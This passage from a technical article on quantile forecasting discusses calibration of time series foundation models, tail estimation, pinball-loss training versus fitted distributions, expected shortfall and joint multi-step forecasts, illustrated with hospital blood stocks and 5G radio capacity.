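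A larger study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026), had less reassuring results. It tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, again at levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The average gap ranged from 4.8 points for Moirai-Large to 14.7 for Sundial, whose 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. The five models that predict the parameters of a distribution had gaps of 4.8 to 5.4 points, and the five trained on quantiles had gaps of 5.0 to 7.4. The models differ in many other ways, but these results give no sign that training on the pinball loss produces more accurate coverage.

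These figures pool all forecast steps, so too much coverage at one step can offset too little at another. The average gap was about 40% larger when each step was measured separately. In an extreme case, Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled gap of only 0.8 points, but coverage was off by as much as 38 points at some hours.

Coverage can also depend on how high or low the forecast is. Chronos-T5-Small's forecasts of Seattle traffic speeds at five-minute intervals had a pooled coverage gap of about 3 percentage points. Among the lowest fifth of its 0.9 forecasts, which predict congestion, 29% of speeds were above the forecast instead of 10%. Among the highest fifth, only 4% were. Someone who relied on the 0.9 forecast in congestion would be acting as if the cost ratio were 2.4.

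The study then relabelled the forecasts' levels to try to correct them. If 90% of held-out outcomes fall below the forecast labelled 0.95, that forecast becomes the new 0.9 quantile. Labels learned from the earliest 20% of forecasts reduced the pooled gap by 37% on later data. The gap measured separately for each step fell by only 19%, because a single relabelling moves all steps in the same direction. Choosing the 20% at random reduced the pooled gap by 67%, but that relies on outcomes a forecaster wouldn't have yet.

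These results mean that a model's published average coverage is a poor substitute for checking its coverage at the lead times and in the conditions that matter to the user. The check can lead to a different operating point, as it did for the New South Wales rainfall forecasts.

### Sparse tails

Checking or correcting a quantile gets harder as its level rises, because fewer outcomes exceed it. Each forecast in the table is the sample quantile of 1,000 independent outcomes from one distribution. The third column gives the one-standard-deviation range for the share of future outcomes above the forecast, and the last column gives the cost ratios for which those shares would be right.

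| Level | Expected exceedances in 1,000 | Typical share of future misses | Corresponding cost ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 9.1% to 10.9% | 8 to 10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 4.3% to 5.7% | 17 to 22 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.7% to 1.3% | 75 to 145 |

The range at 0.99 is narrow in percentage points, but the number of misses can vary within it by a factor of nearly two. Dependence between outcomes adds to this uncertainty. If the ten exceedances all come from two storms, they contain little more information than two independent outcomes would.

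Extreme-value methods use less extreme outcomes to estimate the far tail. A common version chooses a threshold u that a share p of outcomes exceed, such as the 0.9 quantile with p = 0.1. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which outcomes exceed u. Theory shows that this distribution is a good approximation for a wide class of outcomes if the threshold is high enough. It has a scale β and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ gives a heavier tail, and the quantile at a higher level τ is

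u + (β/ξ) [(p/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1].

When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and the formula becomes u + β ln(p/(1 − τ)). For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, u is 2.30 and β is 1, so the formula gives a 0.99 quantile of 2.30 + ln 10 = 4.61, which is the true value.

This method uses 100 exceedances instead of ten, but it depends heavily on the estimated shape. With u and β fixed, changing ξ from 0 to 0.2 raises the 0.99 quantile from 4.6 to 5.2 and the 0.999 quantile from 6.9 to 9.9. With 100 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so we can barely distinguish the two shapes from the data. A lower threshold would provide more exceedances, but the theory might no longer apply.

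### Asking a model for a level it never learned

Some forecasting software accepts a request for any quantile level even if the network learned only a few. t0-alpha has outputs at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Its software interpolates between these levels and uses the nearest one for requests outside them, so a request for 0.99 returns the 0.9 forecast. On 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the requested 0.99 quantile covered 89.3% of outcomes. A user whose misses cost 99 times as much as false alarms would therefore get a forecast suited to a ratio of about 8, and more than ten times as many misses as expected. Throughout the trained range, pooled coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level.

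Meyer and colleagues also tried extending the forecasts with an exponential tail through the 0.75 and 0.9 outputs, which sets the 0.99 forecast to the 0.9 forecast plus 2.5 times the gap between those two outputs. If the hospital's forecasts were 6 units at 0.75 and 10 at 0.9, the 0.99 forecast would be about 20. The extension raised coverage at 0.99 to 98.4% and nearly halved the pinball loss at that level, without any retraining.

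They compared several approaches on 12 of the tasks. The last column shows how often the outcome fell between the predicted 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, which should be 80% of the time.

| Model | How it produces a 0.99 quantile | Coverage at 0.95 | Coverage at 0.99 | Coverage of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha as released | Returns the 0.9 forecast | 88.9% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| TiRex | Returns the 0.9 forecast | 89.3% | 89.3% | 79.4% |
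| t0-alpha with exponential tails | Extends the outer two outputs | 93.7% | 97.6% | 79.8% |
| Toto 1.0 | Draws 256 samples from a fitted distribution | 93.0% | 97.6% | 78.3% |
| Chronos-2 | Has a trained output at 0.99 | 94.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |

Chronos-2, the only model here trained at 0.99, had the best coverage at that level and the worst for the 80% interval. This is modest evidence for training a model at the extreme levels a user needs. But 1.6% of outcomes still fell above its 0.99 quantile, instead of 1%, and the simple exponential extension did nearly as well. Twelve tasks are too few to tell whether a difference of 0.8 points would hold on other tasks.

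A small coverage gap in the tail can mean many more misses than intended. The November 2026 study reports an average gap of 1.1 points for Chronos-2 at the 0.99 level, compared with 4.6 points at 0.9, and concludes that the better models' errors shrink towards the tails. This is true in percentage points, but coverage at 0.99 can be at most 1 point too high. An average gap of 1.1 points therefore means that coverage on some datasets was too low by more than that, with at least twice as many misses as there should be.

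Relabelling can make the tail worse if the held-out check leaves the tail out. When the new labels were learned only from levels 0.1 to 0.9, isotonic regression, the most flexible method in the study, doubled the gap at 0.99 from 5.3 to 10.6 points on average across four models. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, reduced the gap from 5.3 to 2.7 points.

### Better coverage can come with a higher loss

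Coverage depends on how often outcomes exceed a forecast, while the pinball loss also depends on how far outcomes are from the forecast. The forecast with the most accurate coverage can therefore have a higher loss than one with less accurate coverage.

Suppose the hospital again has equal numbers of quiet and busy days, with standard deviations of 2 and 6 units. A fixed margin of 5.16 units above the mean covers exactly 90% of all days, while margins of 1.1 times each day's own standard deviation cover only 86%. Yet at a cost ratio of 9, the average pinball loss is 0.84 (842 euros a day) for the fixed margin and 0.71 (714 euros a day) for the adaptive margins. The adaptive forecast is below the true 90% quantile every day, but it holds more extra blood on busy days, when the hospital is more likely to need it.

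Lee (2026), in *A Markov duration model with power-law decay via level—slope matching*, compared models that forecast how long the price of stock-index futures or Nvidia shares will take to move by a given amount. Some models did better on pinball loss, while others came closer to the expected share of outcomes in the predicted tails. Someone choosing among these models by coverage alone could therefore pick one with a higher pinball loss.

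## Does a directly trained quantile cost less than one taken from a fitted distribution?

A planner can save money by acting on a high quantile instead of the mean, and may save more by training a network on the pinball loss to get that quantile. Studies often report the two savings as one. In the hospital example, stocking the 0.9 sample quantile instead of the mean cut the average cost from 2,000 to 1,300 euros a day. Stocking the mean plus a normal safety margin also cost 1,300 euros, so the whole saving came from the quantile level, not the method used to estimate it.

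### Radio capacity in a 5G network

The operator of a 5G base station has to decide how many physical resource blocks (units of radio capacity) to reserve for each of the directional beams that carry its data. Reserving too few slows users' connections, and reserving too many wastes energy. Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues (2026) assumed that a missing block is nine times as bad as a spare one, which implies reserving the 0.9 quantile of demand.

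The dataset contained hourly demand for 2,880 beams. The training data covered weeks 1 to 5 for 150 beams, 50 each with high, medium and low traffic, and the test data came from 450 other beams. Each forecast covered one week (168 hours). The first test was in week 6, straight after training, and the second was in week 11, after a four-week gap.

For two baselines, the amount reserved was the central forecast. These were SARIMA, a classical statistical model with seasonal patterns, and an LSTM, a recurrent neural network, trained on squared error. For four other models, it was the 0.9 quantile. A second LSTM and one version of DeepAR took that quantile from a fitted normal distribution. Another version of DeepAR and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), an attention-based network that forecasts all 168 hours at once, were trained to predict it directly with the pinball loss. The cost in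 the table is 0.9 times the average shortage plus 0.1 times the average surplus, which is the pinball loss at 0.9.

| Forecaster | Week 6 shortage | Week 6 surplus | Week 6 cost | Week 11 shortage | Week 11 surplus | Week 11 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA, central forecast | 0.114 | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.149 | 0.210 | 0.155 |
| LSTM, squared error | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.092 | 0.524 | 0.135 |
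| LSTM, normal distribution | 0.034 | 0.500 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.649 | 0.139 |
| DeepAR, normal distribution | 0.044 | 0.443 | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.710 | 0.114 |
| DeepAR, pinball loss | 0.029 | 0.556 | 0.082 | 0.027 | 0.971 | 0.121 |
| TFT, pinball loss | 0.034 | 0.440 | 0.075 | 0.052 | 0.691 | 0.116 |

### Most of the saving came from the level

In week 6, the LSTM that fitted a normal distribution and reserved its 0.9 quantile had a 39% lower cost than the LSTM trained on squared error (0.081 against 0.133). It achieved about 90% of the TFT's reduction without the pinball loss, and the TFT had the lowest cost of any model.

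DeepAR is the only direct test of the loss, because the same kind of network was available with both outputs. Training on the pinball loss lowered its cost from 0.084 to 0.082, about 2%. The TFT's cost was a further 9% lower than that of the pinball-trained DeepAR, but both used the pinball loss, so something else must explain that gap. The TFT also had the most accurate median forecasts, perhaps because it doesn't feed its own predictions back into the network hour after hour. Without a TFT that fits a normal distribution, we can't tell how much of its lead depends on the loss.

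Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues report that the TFT cut costs by up to 43.6% relative to the squared-error LSTM. They call that LSTM the strongest deterministic baseline, but SARIMA had lower costs, and the reduction relative to SARIMA is about 36%. Both figures compare a 0.9 quantile with a central forecast, so they mostly measure the benefit of reserving more capacity.

A fairer baseline would be SARIMA plus a safety margin, which the study didn't test. SARIMA's average absolute error in week 6 was 0.254. If each beam's errors were normal and the operator added the right margin, the cost would be about 0.056, lower than for any model in the table. If the errors were shaped like an exponential distribution, it would be about 0.08. These rough estimates suggest that a simple two-step method could have been competitive.

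Reserving the higher quantile also used much more capacity. Compared with always reserving the maximum, SARIMA saved 63.6% of capacity in week 6 and the TFT saved 44.2%. SARIMA's forecasts were low enough for the operator to put a cell to sleep in 28.5% of hours, while the pinball-trained models' forecasts were never low enough to do so.

The study also maps which model costs least at other cost ratios, and in week 6 it is the TFT almost everywhere on the map. The map's boundaries match the table only if the map uses every model's 0.9 quantile at all cost ratios and leaves out the two baselines. In the table, reserving SARIMA's central forecast costs less than reserving the TFT's 0.9 quantile at ratios below about 3.8. The best quantile at a ratio of 3 is 0.75, not 0.9, so the map is a poor guide to choosing a model for other costs.

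### Why did the ranking change after the gap?

In week 11, DeepAR with a normal distribution had the lowest cost, at 0.114, followed by the TFT at 0.116 and the pinball-trained DeepAR at 0.121. Coverage of the TFT's prediction interval fell from 82.0% in week 6 to 71.8% in week 11. The TFT's outermost trained quantile levels are 0.1 and 0.9, which bound an 80% interval, although the paper compares both figures with a 90% target. Measured against 80%, coverage was about right in week 6 and well short in week 11.

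Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues blame drift, a change in the data after training. They argue that the pinball loss fits the training quantiles so tightly that any change in traffic displaces them, while a smooth normal distribution degrades more gracefully. If so, the models that fit a normal distribution should have had the smaller cost increases:

| Forecaster | Increase in cost from week 6 to week 11 |
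|---|---|
| LSTM, normal distribution | 72% |
| TFT, pinball loss | 55% |
| DeepAR, pinball loss | 48% |
| DeepAR, normal distribution | 36% |

The DeepAR pair fits the explanation, but the LSTM with a normal distribution had the largest increase. Its shortages more than doubled even though its interval coverage fell only from 93.1% to 91.0%. Fitting a normal distribution evidently isn't enough to protect a network from drift.

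There is also no general reason why it should. When demand is normal, both methods estimate the same 0.9 quantile, so a later change in demand makes both wrong by the same amount. One method can be more sensitive only if the two networks learned different patterns. For instance, DeepAR forecasts each hour from its previous predictions. If the pinball version feeds high quantiles back as though they were typical hours, its forecasts could climb over the week. This feedback, rather than the loss, might explain the pinball version's large surplus.

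The published figures also contain an inconsistency that could affect the ranking. Average surplus minus average shortage must equal average reserved capacity minus average demand, so the average demand calculated from each model's figures should be the same. In week 6, it is 0.34 for SARIMA and 0.06 for the pinball-trained DeepAR. In week 11, the pinball-trained DeepAR's average surplus of 0.97 is larger than its average reserved capacity of 0.72.

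One possible cause is that the costs include forecasts above a beam's full capacity, while the capacity savings are calculated with forecasts capped at 100%. An operator would have to cap the forecasts, which would remove surplus without adding shortages. If this is the cause, capping would make the pinball-trained DeepAR cost about 0.013 less than the normal version in week 11, and the reversal between them would disappear. The TFT would still cost more than the normal version.

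Even without this problem, two test weeks from one network are too few to distinguish drift from ordinary variation between weeks. The study gives no uncertainty for the costs, and a difference of 0.002 could easily be noise. A better test would train the same network with both outputs several times, then measure costs after gaps of different lengths, with and without retraining. Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues recommend the TFT with periodic retraining at a cost ratio of 9, and a normal distribution where retraining isn't feasible. They report no results with retraining, so their recommendation of the TFT is plausible but untested.

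### How much data makes up for a wrong shape

In simple cases, the trade-off between bias and variance shows how many records each method needs to win. By the analysis of Lan and colleagues, the expected extra cost of a decision about a single quantity is approximately

½ (c_u + c_o) f × (v/n + b²),

where f is the density of demand at the best quantile, n is the number of records, v/n is the variance of the estimate, and b is the error that a wrong shape would leave even with unlimited data. For the sample quantile, b is zero but v is larger. Fitting a distribution first is therefore cheaper when its saving in variance exceeds b².

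For nearly normal demand, the fitted normal has a lower expected cost than the directly trained quantile until the number of records reaches the values below. These values follow from the standard errors given earlier for the two methods.

| Error from the wrong shape, in standard deviations | Crossover at the 0.9 level | Crossover at the 0.99 level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,750 | 25,600 |
| 0.05 | 440 | 4,090 |
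| 0.1 | 110 | 1,020 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 260 |

If the fitted distribution's error is the same at both quantiles, it keeps its advantage over the directly trained quantile up to about nine times as many records at 0.99 as at 0.9, because so few records lie near the extreme quantile. But that error is often larger at higher quantiles. A normal distribution fitted to exponential demand is off by 0.02 standard deviations at 0.9 and by 1.28 at 0.99. Allowing for the exponential's own variability, the fitted normal has the lower loss up to nearly 5,000 records at 0.9 but only up to roughly 50 at 0.99.

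Drift can favour either method. A planner who discards old records because conditions have changed has fewer to work with, which favours fitting a distribution. But if the change also alters the shape of demand, a distribution chosen on old data may have a larger error.

### Simulated stock decisions

Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) simulated orders for five products with a cost ratio of 5, using 10 to 50 records. Even with the smallest samples, the methods ranked as their large-sample theory predicted. Fitting a distribution first was the cheapest method when the assumed distribution was right and the most expensive when the assumed standard deviations were wrong.

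The assumption was badly wrong. For the first product, the model assumed that demand had a standard deviation of 5 when it was actually 1, so the safety margin was five times too large. The ranking changed gradually as the assumed values were moved towards the true ones.

A compromise that keeps the assumed family but chooses its parameters to minimize past cost can beat both methods. In newsvendor simulations by Lan and colleagues, it had the lowest extra cost when the error from the wrong shape was about as large as the noise. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2025) explain its advantage when the family is clearly wrong. Its extra cost settles at a level no higher than that of maximum likelihood, and deviations from that level shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, compared with 1/√n for maximum likelihood. With 100 times as many records, its deviations become about 100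 times smaller, while those of maximum likelihood become about 10 times smaller.

A network could use the same idea if it output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ but was trained with the pinball loss at 0.9 on μ + 1.28σ. Training at that level alone would determine only the sum, so the network would need at least one more level to learn μ and σ separately.

### Wrong shapes that do little harm

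Assuming a distribution of the wrong shape sometimes hardly affects the decision. Lan and colleagues prove that the bias vanishes, to a first approximation, when the true distribution departs from the assumed family in a direction that a change in the family's parameters can imitate. One of their examples multiplies a standard normal density by 1 + tz, where z is the outcome and t is small. The result is slightly skewed, so no normal distribution matches it exactly. With t = 0.2, its 0.9 quantile is 1.46, while a normal distribution with the mean shifted to 0.2 gives 1.48. The original standard normal gives 1.28, so shifting the mean removes nearly 90% of the error.

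A family that can adjust its spread is also safer than one that can't. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) compared normal and exponential models for a newsvendor on simulated demand, and found that the normal model's error was much smaller when the main random component was normal and not significantly larger when it was exponential. The exponential model has only one parameter, which forces its standard deviation to equal its mean. For example, if demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, its 0.9 quantile is 151, but an exponential model with the same mean gives 230. If demand is exponential with a mean of 100, its 0.9 quantile is 230 and a fitted normal gives 228.

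Elmachtoub and colleagues also caution that the correct distribution family may have so many parameters for the available data that a smaller, wrong one leads to decisions with lower loss. A more flexible output distribution therefore doesn't always improve a neural network.

Direct training also needs assumptions when the decision depends on inputs. If a planner could choose any function of the inputs, the one with the lowest past cost would reproduce every past outcome and be useless on a new day. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore exclude unrestricted direct optimisation from their comparison for decisions with inputs. The architecture of a pinball-trained network also limits how the quantile can vary with the inputs, and if those limits are wrong, more data won't remove the error they cause.

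### Nurses and bread

Studies of real decisions suggest that better information about demand can matter more than whether a quantile is trained directly or taken from a fitted distribution. In *The Big Data Newsvendor*, Ban and Rudin (2019) argue for direct training because a demand distribution is hard to specify when there are many inputs, and errors in fitting it can grow when the quantile is computed from it. They tested their methods on nurse staffing in the emergency room of a large UK teaching hospital.

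One method was a linear quantile regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The other took a weighted quantile of past demand, giving more weight to days with similar inputs. On new data, they cost 23% and 24% less than the best-practice benchmark, saving £44,219 and £46,555 a year by the paper's estimate. Both reductions were statistically significant.

But the benchmark was the sample quantile for each day of the week, which also avoids assuming a distribution. The 23% and 24% therefore mainly reflect the use of more inputs and are little evidence on whether training a quantile directly beats fitting a distribution first. Ban and Rudin prove that ignoring relevant inputs can leave an error in the decision however many records the planner has.

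Huber, Müller and colleagues (2019) separated the possible gains more carefully in *A data-driven newsvendor problem*. They used 88 weeks of sales of 11 breads and buns at five shops of a German bakery chain, which had to order each evening for the next day. They varied the demand forecast, how they turned past forecast errors into a safety margin (with a normal distribution or the errors' sample quantile), and whether a model learned the order quantity directly.

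Huber and colleagues found that machine learning did substantially better than traditional methods when the training set was large enough, and that better forecasts contributed more than any other change. They refitted most models every ten days and the neural networks every 50 days, and always forecast one day ahead. Their results are therefore a better guide for a business that retrains regularly than for an operator who leaves a model unchanged for weeks.

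## When costs are not proportional to the error, or one decision covers many forecasts

In most of the examples so far, every missing unit cost the same and each forecast led to its own decision. Many real decisions differ in one of these ways. A quantile is still the best forecast for some costs that aren't proportional to the error, but others require a different kind of forecast. A decision about several places or hours also depends on how their outcomes are related, which separate quantiles don't show.

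### Costs on another scale

Suppose the hospital gets its first 8 units from a local blood bank and any more from another city, which doubles both costs, to 1,800 euros for a missing unit and 200 for a spare one. The total cost is no longer proportional to the error, but the cost ratio is still 9 for every unit, so the 0.9 quantile is still the best amount to stock.

Gneiting calls losses of this kind generalized piecewise linear. They measure both kinds of error on the same increasing scale g:

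L(y, q) = τ (g(y) − g(q)) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(g(q) − g(y)) if y < q.

With g(x) = x, this is the pinball loss. In the hospital's case, g rises by 1 per unit up to 8 and by 2 per unit after that. If g is smooth, the slope of the expected loss at q is g′(q)(F(q) − τ), where g′ is the slope of g. Since g′ is positive, it changes the size of this slope but not its sign, so the minimum stays at the τ-quantile.

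The hospital's ten days show this at τ = 0.85, where the quantile is 10. With g(x) = x², the average loss is 32.0 for a stock of 7 units, 29.5 for 10 and 40.7 for 18. With g(x) = ln(1 + x), the average losses for the same three stocks are 0.220, 0.204 and 0.232.

The scale doesn't affect the best forecast, so we can't infer the scale from the forecast. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, prove that this holds even when forecasters may choose only values that can occur. For example, the PC manufacturer's past forecasts implied a level of 0.8. The company might weigh a shortage four times as heavily as a surplus of the same size, but it might instead apply those weights to errors measured on the scale x². With a forecast of 10, a shortage of 8 units would then cost about nine times as much as a surplus of 8.

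The rule changes if the cost ratio varies from unit to unit. Suppose a missing unit costs 900 euros, while a spare one costs 100 euros for each of the first 8 units stocked and 300 for each unit after that, because the refrigerator is full. The ratio is then 9 for the first 8 units and 3 for the rest. The hospital should stock the 0.9 quantile if it is below 8, the 0.75 quantile if that is above 8, and exactly 8 units otherwise. A network that predicts both quantiles is enough for this decision.

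When any shortage carries a fixed penalty, the best quantile level depends on the distribution of demand. Suppose a spare unit costs 1, a missing one costs 9, and any shortage costs a further 5 because surgeons have to cancel a session. If demand is exponential with mean m, the best level is 1 − 1/(10 + 5/m), which is 0.933 for a mean of 1 and 0.920 for a mean of 2. No single training level suits every day, so the planner would do better with a forecast of the whole distribution.

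### Outcomes far above the quantile

A quantile doesn't show how far outcomes exceed it. Suppose demand exceeds 10 units on 10% of days at each of two hospitals, so both have a 0.9 quantile of 10. On those days, the excess is exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 units at the first hospital and 20 at the second. Demand above 30 units occurs about once in 220,000 days at the first and once in 27 days at the second.

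If the cost ratio is 9, both hospitals should stock 10 units, because one more unit would be needed on just under 10% of days at either hospital. But shortages would cost an average of 180 euros a day at the first hospital and 1,800 at the second, so the quantile is a poor guide to how much money to set aside. If large shortages are also disproportionately costly, the second hospital should stock more than the first.

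Expectiles, Huber quantiles and expected shortfall all depend to some extent on the size of the excess. The table shows each at level 0.85 for the hospital's ten days, first with the original worst day of 18 units and then with that day changed to 180 units.

| Forecast at level 0.85 | Worst day 18 | Worst day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 10 | 10 |
| Huber quantile, capped at 4 units | 8.8 | 8.8 |
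| Expectile | 9.3 | 71.7 |
| Expected shortfall | 15.3 | 123.3 |

### Expectiles and Huber quantiles

The τ-expectile is the value x for which

τ × average shortfall = (1 − τ) × average excess,

where the shortfall is the amount by which the outcome is above x and the excess is the amount by which it is below. A quantile balances how often outcomes fall on each side, while an expectile balances how far away they are. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean. Squaring the errors in the pinball loss, while keeping its weights, gives a loss that the expectile minimises. It therefore suits someone whose costs grow with the square of the error, so that a shortage of 10 units is four times as bad as one of 5.

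An expectile's level isn't its coverage. The 0.9 expectile covers about 81% of outcomes under a normal distribution and 87% under an exponential one.

Expectiles also suit some yes-or-no decisions. The bet described earlier had fixed stakes, so the bettor needed a quantile. Ehm and colleagues contrast that bet with an investment in which someone pays a fixed price for a share of a company's uncertain future profits. The gain or loss depends on how far the profits are above or below the price. If the government taxes gains at 50% and allows no deduction for losses, the investor should buy when the 1/3-expectile of the profits exceeds the price. With no tax, the investor should use the mean instead.

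Huber quantiles cap each error before balancing errors above the forecast against those below it. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, shows that they suit decisions with limited gains and losses, such as an ice cream seller's choice of whether to work at a stadium. Profits rise with the temperature until the cart is empty, and losses can't exceed the day's fixed costs because unsold stock keeps. A Huber quantile is close to the ordinary quantile when the cap is very small and close to the expectile when it is very large. With a cap in between, it can fall outside the range between them, as the table shows.

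The corresponding loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology chose a symmetric version for temperature forecasts because it matched two preferences of the Bureau's team. The team preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also preferred a 9°C error and a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error reverses the first preference and squared error the second, but a Huber loss that becomes linear at 3°C matches both.

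### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall at level τ is the average of the worst fraction 1 − τ of outcomes. The two hospitals both have a 0.9 quantile of 10 units, but expected shortfall at that level is 12 units at the first and 30 at the second. It helps in deciding how large a reserve to hold against bad days. *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that banking regulators have replaced the quantile with expected shortfall as the standard measure of market risk.

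No loss has expected shortfall as its best forecast for every distribution. To see why, suppose there are two types of day:

- On the first type, demand is 0 with probability 0.9, and 2 or 10 with probability 0.05 each.
- On the second type, demand is 4 with probability 0.9 and 6 with probability 0.1.

The expected shortfall at level 0.9 is 6 on both types of day. If a suitable loss existed, a forecast of 6 would minimise its expected value on each. If the types are equally common and the planner can't tell them apart, the expected loss is the average of the two, so 6 would still be the best forecast. But the average demand on the worst tenth of all days is then 6.5. Gneiting uses distributions of this form to prove the result, and notes that the sum of two different quantiles generally has the same problem.

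A network can still learn expected shortfall together with the quantile. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) prove in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that the pair has a loss of its own under mild conditions. For positive outcomes, one such loss for a quantile forecast q and an expected shortfall forecast e is

ln e + (1/e) [q + max(y − q, 0)/(1 − τ)].

For any e, the average of the expression in brackets is lowest when q is the τ-quantile. That lowest average is the expected shortfall, and it is the best value of e once q is right. The two forecasts have to share a loss because the best e depends on q. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) show in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* that the part of the loss containing e can't be split into separate losses for the two forecasts.

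The quantity in brackets also links expected shortfall to the pinball loss. Expected shortfall equals the mean plus the lowest expected pinball loss divided by 1 − τ. For the ten days, this gives 5 + 1.55/0.15 = 15.3. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) draws a parallel with the variance, which is the lowest expected squared error. A model can learn the variance jointly with the mean.

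Yu and colleagues train two networks in sequence. For the upper tail, the first estimates the quantile using the pinball loss, and the second estimates the average of the expression in brackets, with the first network's forecast as q. Small errors in q barely change that average because it is at its minimum, and therefore flat, at the true quantile.

The second network's targets can be very noisy. If the 0.9 quantile forecast is 10 units, the target is 10 on every day with demand of 10 or less, but 90 on a day with demand of 18. Yu and colleagues therefore use a Huber loss for the second network when outcomes have heavy tails, which limits the influence of extreme days but adds some bias. They applied the method to the effect of El Niño on extreme precipitation in the United States.

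### Several places at once

Suppose two hospitals have independent, exponentially distributed demand, each with a mean of 1. The 0.9 quantile is 2.30 for each, so their sum is 4.61. As in the earlier example with normal demand, the 0.9 quantile of the total is lower, at 3.89. A shared stock of 4.61 would cover the total 94% of the time, but the chance that demand exceeds the 0.9 quantile in at least one hospital is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

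The right amount therefore depends on whether the hospitals can share. If they can't, each should stock 2.30, and their combined expected cost at a cost ratio of 9 is 4.61. If they can, a shared stock of 3.89 lowers the cost to 3.09. Adding the two hospitals' quantiles would give a shared stock of 4.61 and a cost of 3.27, about 6% more. A regional manager who instead wants a 90% chance that neither hospital runs short needs the 0.949 quantile at each, or 2.97 units.

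These figures for totals and joint risks assume that the two hospitals' demands are independent. The table shows how they change if the demands always rise together, or if one is always high when the other is low. Each hospital's own distribution is the same in every row.

| Relation between the hospitals | 0.9 quantile of the total | At least one exceeds its 0.9 quantile | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
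| Always high together | 4.61 | 10% | 10% |
| Independent | 3.89 | 19% | 1% |
| One high when the other is low | 3.05 | 20% | 0% |

Adding the quantiles of separate forecasts can also underestimate the quantile of their total. Suppose two districts each have an independent 6% chance of a cloudburst that brings 10 mm of rain, and otherwise stay dry. The 0.9 quantile for each district is zero, but the chance of at least one cloudburst is 11.6%, so the 0.9 quantile of the total is 10 mm.

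A map of 0.95 quantiles, like the Dutch maps of 0.9 quantiles, doesn't show a plausible single storm. Yet the chance that rain exceeds its 0.95 quantile in at least one district can be high, about 40% with ten independent districts.

The US National Weather Service publishes a snowfall map of this kind, in which each place has a 10% chance of getting more snow than the map shows, and suggests it as an upper-end scenario for planning. Using the map this way is sensible for a town deciding how many snowploughs to have ready. A state that added up the whole map to set its road-salt budget would probably buy more salt than it needed for a one-in-ten storm.

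### The risk of a whole path

Separate hourly quantiles have the same limitation. Suppose pollution has a 10% chance of exceeding the legal limit in each of the next three hours. The chance that it exceeds the limit in all three is 0.1% if the hours are independent and 10% if it exceeds the limit in either all three hours or none, but the hourly forecasts are the same in both cases.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that forecasts for separate time steps can't determine the probabilities of such events. They group forecasting problems into six tasks and work out which kinds of forecast support each. Sampled paths support all six. The table shows what a user with only separate quantiles needs.

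| Task | Example | What separate quantiles need |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for one time step | Furnace temperature each minute | Nothing more, within the trained levels |
| Band for the whole path | Processor use over a day | A correction for the number of steps, or a model of dependence |
| Probability of an event over the period | Weekly loss above a limit | A model of dependence |
| Time or length of a threshold crossing | Machine vibration above a safety limit | A model of dependence |
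| Total over the period | Demand in a holiday week | Approximate means for the expected total; a model of dependence for its quantiles |
| Realistic scenarios | Passenger loads on a metro | A model of dependence |

To be at least 90% sure that demand stays below the forecast in all 24 hours, the planner can correct for the number of hours by using the 1 − 0.1/24 = 0.996 quantile for each. This works however the hours are related, but it is far too cautious if hours of high demand tend to occur together. None of the forecasters described earlier provides a quantile that high.

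By contrast, Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that treating the hours as independent usually underestimates how long a series stays high, because high values tend to follow one another.

### Train on the total, or sample joint futures

If the decision depends on one total that can be specified in advance, the simplest remedy is to train on that total. A regional blood bank can add up past demand across its hospitals and train a network on the sums with the pinball loss at 0.9. The network estimates the 0.9 quantile of total demand without a separate model of how demand at the hospitals is related. The same method works for a day's highest hourly demand or the longest run above a limit.

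This approach is less flexible because each new question needs a new output and more training. It can also leave few independent examples, since two years of daily records contain only 104 separate weekly totals. A bank that serves changing groups of hospitals would do better with joint samples, each of which gives one possible demand for every hospital on the same day. The bank can add up the demands of any group of hospitals within each sample and take the 0.9 quantile of the sums.

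A forecaster can build joint samples from quantile forecasts with a copula, a model of how outcomes move together that leaves each outcome's own distribution unchanged. With a Gaussian copula, the forecaster draws correlated normal values, converts each to a level between 0 and 1, and takes the forecast quantile at that level. For example, if the draws for two neighbouring hours are 1.28 and 0.84, the sample uses the first hour's 0.9 quantile and the second hour's 0.8 quantile. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) uses a copula to produce joint samples in one pass through the network. The main version of this method takes the correlation from each series' own history, according to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026).

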